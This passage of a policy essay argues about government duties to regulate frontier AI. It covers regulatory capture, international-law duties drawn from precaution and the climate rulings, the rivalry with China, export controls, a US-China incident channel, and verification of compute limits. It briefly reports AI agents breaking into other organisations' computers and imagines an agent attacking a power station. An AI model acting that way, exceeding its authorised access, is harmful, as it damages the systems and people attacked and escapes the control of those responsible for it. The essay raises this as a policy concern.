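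Bad standards can also last, because companies build their procedures around them, auditors sell services based on them, and both then resist replacing them. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI audits that a start-up developed with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large businesses. Such a group knows what corporate customers need but has less reason to think about people who neither buy nor sell AI, so Congress should ask what the framework leaves out before turning it into law. Expiry dates would help, because the regulator would have to defend each standard again every few years.

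The accord gives some support to fears of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own rules. According to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before the signing, and he reportedly drafted the text. In July 2025 his company had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is more detailed and is backed by a regulator. The fact that a company wrote the first draft does not prove that the result is bad, but the draft asks the companies for little more than they already do, as one would expect from capture.

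The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a reason not to let companies write the rules, whether voluntary or mandatory. It is also a reason to let states set stricter rules, as the three federal proposals do, because a company that won over a federal regulator would still have to deal with California and New York.

The most respectable objection is about democracy. Voters elect leaders to weigh safety against other goods, and a president may honestly give more weight to growth, medical research or, as many in Washington do, rivalry with China. Suppose that a slowdown would cost the country G in lost growth, and would lower the chance of a catastrophe costing D by x. Looking only at these costs, the slowdown is worthwhile if

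x > G / D

If G is $300 billion and D is $10 trillion, it has to lower the chance by more than 3 percentage points. A leader who thinks it would lower the chance by only 1 point can reasonably say no, and an expert who disagrees has no right to overrule that leader.

The objection defends only leaders who have made such a judgement. On the day of the accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which implies that there isn't much of a choice to make. It is also unclear whether voters share his priorities. A poll for the newsletter Transformer, which Hashim edits, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. One poll cannot settle a policy, but it makes it harder to defend inaction as respect for the public's wishes.

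### The president, Congress and its members

The president has done part of what he could. He brought rivals into one room, got them to promise outside audits, and had officials attach dates to that promise. But he still opposes federal legislation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An accord can be a sensible first step while a law is on its way, and Amodei and Zuckerberg both called this one "a start". But a president who offers an accord in place of a law and tries to remove existing laws is refusing most of the duty to change conditions, and his efforts against state laws come close to breaching the negative duty not to thwart others.

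Congress has the clearest power to act and the weakest excuse for not acting. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among legislators on what to do, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". He also said that technology had made the solutions in an earlier House report obsolete. Disagreement is an obstacle for any one member, but for Congress as a whole it is a form of unwillingness, and on Lawford-Smith's account an agent cannot count its own unwillingness as a constraint. If ideas go out of date while Congress discusses them, that is a reason to give a regulator the power to update the rules.

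The sponsors of the three proposals have a better record. They have turned general concern into text that companies, lawyers and other members can criticise, and Maloy did so as the only Republican on the SAFE draft. But bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. If Trump vetoed one and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the bill would need many Republican votes.

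## Whether states have a legal duty to regulate AI and to cooperate

Opponents of these bills often answer that China would not wait. Developers make a similar excuse when they say they cannot be careful while their rivals race. A government can likewise say it cannot restrain its companies while another government lets its own race, and no world authority can bind them both. On Velasquez's reasoning, neither government would then have any obligation.

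Under international law, states owe duties to each other and to people, although nobody can force them to perform most of these duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though no treaty mentions that risk.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

The argument combines two sources of law. One is the precautionary principle. As the Rio Declaration of 1992 puts it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The other is the right to life, which appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties. It is also part of customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them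 as law. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Many experts think AI could end human life, but scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. The precautionary principle covers uncertain threats of this kind. It began in environmental law, but states have extended it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it also applies to AI.
3. The right to life forbids states to kill arbitrarily. It also requires them to protect people from other dangers, including natural disasters and the activities of private companies.
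4. Read together with the precautionary principle, this duty covers grave threats that are neither certain nor imminent.
5. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and create laws and agencies to control it. For other dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has required rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision.

The third step is needed because human rights law does not bind companies directly. But a state may breach a human rights treaty by letting a developer build a dangerous model.

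Druzin and his co-authors find a duty to cooperate in the same principle. In 2001, after Ireland objected to a British plant that made nuclear fuel, an international tribunal ordered the two countries to exchange information about the risks because "prudence and caution" required it.

### Where the inference is weakest

The second step is the most doubtful. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule. They also cite a specialist who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. The treaties on chemicals and biotechnology may even weaken their argument. States extended the principle to those fields by writing it into agreements, which suggests that they would have to do the same for AI.

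The fourth step is also difficult because, in policing cases, the European Court has asked whether officials knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to somebody's life. Druzin and colleagues reply that this test would make human rights law less useful against grave but uncertain dangers. That is a good reason to want a different test, but it does not prove that the law contains one.

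The precedents cited for a broader test concern dangers that are better understood than those of AI. One case concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993, two years after experts had warned officials. Another was brought to the United Nations Human Rights Committee by islanders who expected rising seas to make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

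Even if every step of the argument holds, the duty is vague. The principle calls for cost-effective measures, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. They are attracted to a stricter version, in which developers would have to prove a product safe before selling it, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support.

Enforcement is also a problem. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that the rights in it would not be directly enforceable in American courts. China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. The European Court has no authority over either country.

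The principle has firmer legal support as a permission to regulate than as a duty to do so. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists when it protects health. A country that restricts dangerous AI models would therefore have a good defence if a trading partner complained.

The case for a duty is also stronger for harms less extreme than extinction. Nobody disputes that AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that knows its companies' agents are attacking foreign systems and does nothing is much closer to breaching this established rule than one that ignores a disputed forecast of extinction.

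### What the climate rulings add

The closest decided cases concern climate change, where many states contribute to a harm that none can prevent alone. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little to protect them from climate change. The Court agreed that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Switzerland had set no carbon budget or equivalent limit on its emissions, and International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that it had missed earlier targets.

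The Swiss government had implied that a small country's emissions were too small to matter. The Court replied that it was enough to show that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". Nobody had to show that the harm would not have occurred if Switzerland had acted. This reasoning fits AI well because each dangerous model adds its own risk, so a state that keeps one from being built lowers the total whatever other states do.

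The Court also gave states more freedom over how to achieve serious reductions than over whether to aim for them. The same approach to AI would let a government choose between licences, liability and limits on computing power, but would not let it do nothing.

A similar claim about AI would face several obstacles. The Court relied on strong scientific evidence and on promises Switzerland had made under the Paris Agreement. It rejected the complaints of four individual women because climate change had not affected them severely enough, and it does not hear complaints brought simply on behalf of the public. People who fear a future violation need convincing evidence that it will affect them personally. The Court also did not rule on the right to life, which Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on.

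The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) went further, finding that customary law requires every state to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in doing so, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the opinion as authoritative but non-binding guidance.

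The standard for prevention is due diligence, which means making a proper effort with the means available. A state can meet this standard even if harm occurs, and can breach it before any harm occurs. The standard is more demanding when harm is more likely or more serious, and when the state is more capable. States must seek the scientific information they need, assess the risks of major projects, regulate companies, enforce the rules and, where necessary, warn and consult other states.

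In answer to governments that blamed private companies, the Court said that a state is responsible for failing to regulate a company, though not for the company's emissions as such. It added that subsidising fossil fuels or granting licences to explore for them may be part of that failure. By analogy, a government that gives an AI developer land, electricity and contracts without any safety conditions is itself contributing to the danger.

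The Court held that states must make "good faith efforts" to find some form of collective action, though they do not have to conclude a treaty. This requirement is close to the duty to change conditions, and to Collins's view that agents who cannot yet act as a group must take steps towards becoming one. The Court also held that states may not treat their efforts as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

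How much of this applies to AI depends on differences between the two dangers:

| | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the danger | "Indisputably established", according to the Court | Strong for some harms, disputed for extinction |
| Who contributes | Every state | Mainly the few states that host developers, chip makers and large data centres |
| How to measure a state's share | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | No agreed unit, though computing power is a rough guide |
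| Agreed limit | 1.5°C of warming | None |
| Treaties | Several, with duties for nearly every state | None on catastrophic risk |

The largest gap is that AI has no threshold comparable to 1.5°C, which a court can use to assess a country's climate plan. The independent scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 may eventually provide better evidence, as a similar panel did for the climate. Responsibility is easier to assign for AI, however, because its development is concentrated. Each of nearly 200 countries can argue that its emissions are too small to matter, but the United States cannot plausibly say that about its AI companies.

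The duty to seek information applies especially strongly to AI. A government that doubts the danger has a reason to test models and inspect companies, because it cannot otherwise learn whether its doubts are justified. International law probably already supports a modest duty to investigate, supervise, warn and negotiate in good faith, but it does not yet clearly require any state to limit the pace of AI development.

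### American constitutional law

The United States has the most advanced AI developers, but its constitution requires much less of its government. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the guarantee of due process restricts what the state may do to people but does not generally require it to protect them from each other.

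The state does owe protection to people it holds in custody, and many lower courts also recognize a duty when officials create or increase a danger. Someone harmed by an AI system might argue that officials did so by urging companies to race. That claim would probably fail, because courts usually look for a much closer connection between an official's conduct and a particular victim.

An American version of the Swiss case would therefore probably fail. But *DeShaney* concerns what judges can order under the Constitution. The Court said that the people of Wisconsin could create a duty to protect children through ordinary legislation, and Congress could do the same for AI. The ruling also does not affect the United States' duties to other countries, because a country cannot use its own constitution to excuse a breach of international law.

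### The argument from rivalry with China

The political case against regulation is harder to answer than the constitutional one. A country that falls behind a hostile power might lose its security or its freedom to govern itself, while a company that falls behind risks bankruptcy. The case rests on the assumptions that AI will soon improve itself, so that a lead of a few months grows into lasting military superiority, that China will not slow down, and that nobody could check if it promised to. If these assumptions are right, American restraint would remove only part of the danger from AI, and would make it more likely that an authoritarian government controls the technology.

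If restraint lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe costing D by x, and raises the chance of foreign domination costing H by y, it is worthwhile only if

xD > yH

If the two outcomes are equally bad, and restraint lowers the chance of the first by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of the second by 3, a responsible government would keep racing, even though it takes the danger from AI seriously.

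Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy that results from such thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that moving a month faster always does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri accepts national security as the goal but challenges three assumptions about how to reach it.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public models. If leads disappear this quickly, a short delay gives up little, so y is small. But public models are weak evidence of what companies use internally, and the rivalry argument assumes that self-improving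 AI will make leads last longer than they have so far. Abiri's evidence weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it.

The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is a fair answer to complaints about audits and reporting, but not to complaints about limits on the pace of development, which are supposed to slow developers down.

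His third challenge is the most persuasive. He argues that a country without oversight is more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Theft is an even simpler example, because if Chinese spies can copy an American model, the money spent on building it faster also helps China. Requiring developers to protect their models therefore preserves the American lead. Chinese companies have also kept up even though China has required providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities since 2023, mostly to control the chatbots' output.

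The rivalry argument is therefore at most a case against slowing down alone. It is not a reason to oppose security standards, incident reports or outside inspection, or to refuse to slow down together with China. Companies that use it against regulation in general also help create the conditions they complain about. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

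Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. Each government may be right that the other is unwilling to slow down, but it, like a developer, can find out only by making a serious offer.

### Buying time with export controls

A government could also try to slow its rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters argue that a larger lead would let American developers be more careful. For example, if controls extended the lead from three months to nine, developers could spend six months on safety and still be three months ahead.

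American companies compete mainly with each other. A nine-month lead over China does not protect Anthropic from competition with OpenAI, so the companies will use the extra time to compete unless a common rule requires them to use it for safety. Export controls can therefore support domestic regulation but cannot replace it.

American export controls on chips also have drawbacks. They encourage China to build its own chip industry, which foreigners would find harder to monitor, and they make American talk of shared safety look like an attempt to stay ahead. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the chip maker Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. That decision is hard to reconcile with the controls being meant either to make AI safer or to keep the United States ahead of China.

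### The hotline and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026 the United States and China took a small step towards cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed early warnings of potential threats.

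After the visit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well.

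The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power station, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack and help to stop the agent. The International Court of Justice expects this kind of warning from states whose activities endanger others. But the announced wording does not define an incident, require anyone to report one, or limit what either country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

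The United States and the Soviet Union offer an encouraging precedent. They set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The same leaders wanted both, though the hotline did not cause the treaty.

In a broader proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. The four subjects do not include a limit on the pace of development, but disclosure and independent checks would make such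 a limit easier to agree on later.

Burnham is less convincing about the order of events. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that he thinks international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Britain can regulate the companies in its jurisdiction while it negotiates, and other countries would take its proposals more seriously if it had already adopted them at home.

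### What each side would have to be able to check

Amodei's third step, an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, requires that each country be able to detect cheating in time to respond.

Suppose the United States leads China by L months and both stop at the same moment. If one of them secretly resumes at the old pace, it gains one month of progress every month. Suppose also that a lead of A months would be decisive. China would first have to catch up, so the United States has L + A months in which to detect the cheating and respond. China has only A − L months, because the United States starts ahead. If A is 12, the results are:

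| | American lead of 3 months | American lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the United States to catch China | 15 months | 21 months |
| Time for China to catch the United States | 9 months | 3 months |

Export controls that lengthen the US lead make an agreement safer for the United States and riskier for China. If secret AI research progressed twice as fast, all these times would halve. Verification has to be fast as well as accurate, and it becomes harder the longer governments wait.

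The location of computing power is the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which come from a few factories. Governments could count the chips at the factory and record who buys them. Large data centres are visible in satellite images and use as much electricity as a city.

Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep a record of the whole training process. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots match the record. They would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden project uses a share f of the chips, and any chip that took part would reveal it, the chance that a random sample of n chips exposes the project is about

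1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the project uses 10 per cent of the chips, inspectors who sample 44 chips have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. If it uses 1 per cent, they need to sample about 460 for the same chance. Inspectors can manage samples of this size even in a very large data centre, but they cannot sample chips they do not know about. Smuggled chips and secret factories are therefore a greater threat to an agreement than cheating at a declared site.

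Some progress would fall outside this system, because researchers can discover a better training method with few chips, and a company can get more out of a model it has already trained. Inspection could also expose commercial or military secrets, so both countries would need equipment that confirms compliance without copying the model and that each could take apart to check for spying devices. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers would help, but both are less reliable in an authoritarian country.

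Judging by earlier arms treaties, a first AI agreement should probably limit the largest training runs in known data centres and leave out promises that nobody can check. The test ban of 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without any inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

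Building a verification system is arguably the first *joint* duty of the United States and China. The work is useful whether or not the other side is honest, doesn't require either country to pause AI development in the meantime, and removes the best excuse for refusing a pause later. Either country can start alone by developing the tools and testing them on its own data centres. A domestic regulator that tracks chips and sends evaluators into companies would build much of the same system. It would also help the government learn what its own developers are doing, which it can hardly prove to others without knowing itself.

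A state's duty to control dangerous models at home does not depend on verification, however. Under RAND's model, an agreement would also need penalties or rewards, so verification alone may not be enough. A government that refuses to discuss restraint without reliable verification, but spends almost nothing on developing it, is using the lack of verification as an excuse.

### What other states owe

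Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. The climate opinion suggests that they still have duties, because every state has a duty to cooperate, though how much a state must do depends on its capability.

Some of these countries have considerable influence. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies most of the special memory they need. Their governments could require buyers to accept tracking and inspection. Countries that host large data centres could set similar conditions for approving new ones. A single large market can also influence developers by refusing models that fail its standards, as the European Union can already do.

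A small country with none of these advantages can still affect the law. Vanuatu, a Pacific state with about 300,000 people, led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask for the climate opinion. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice a similar question about AI. One risk is that the Court might find that states owe less than campaigners hope, and governments would then cite the opinion as permission. It may be wiser to wait until the new scientific panel has produced evidence the Court could use.

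All states can also avoid becoming a refuge for developers that want to escape stricter rules elsewhere. This is a modest demand on a rich country, but a poor country that turns away a reckless developer gives up jobs and tax revenue to protect everybody. Richer countries should make up part of that loss, as they did when poorer countries phased out CFCs.
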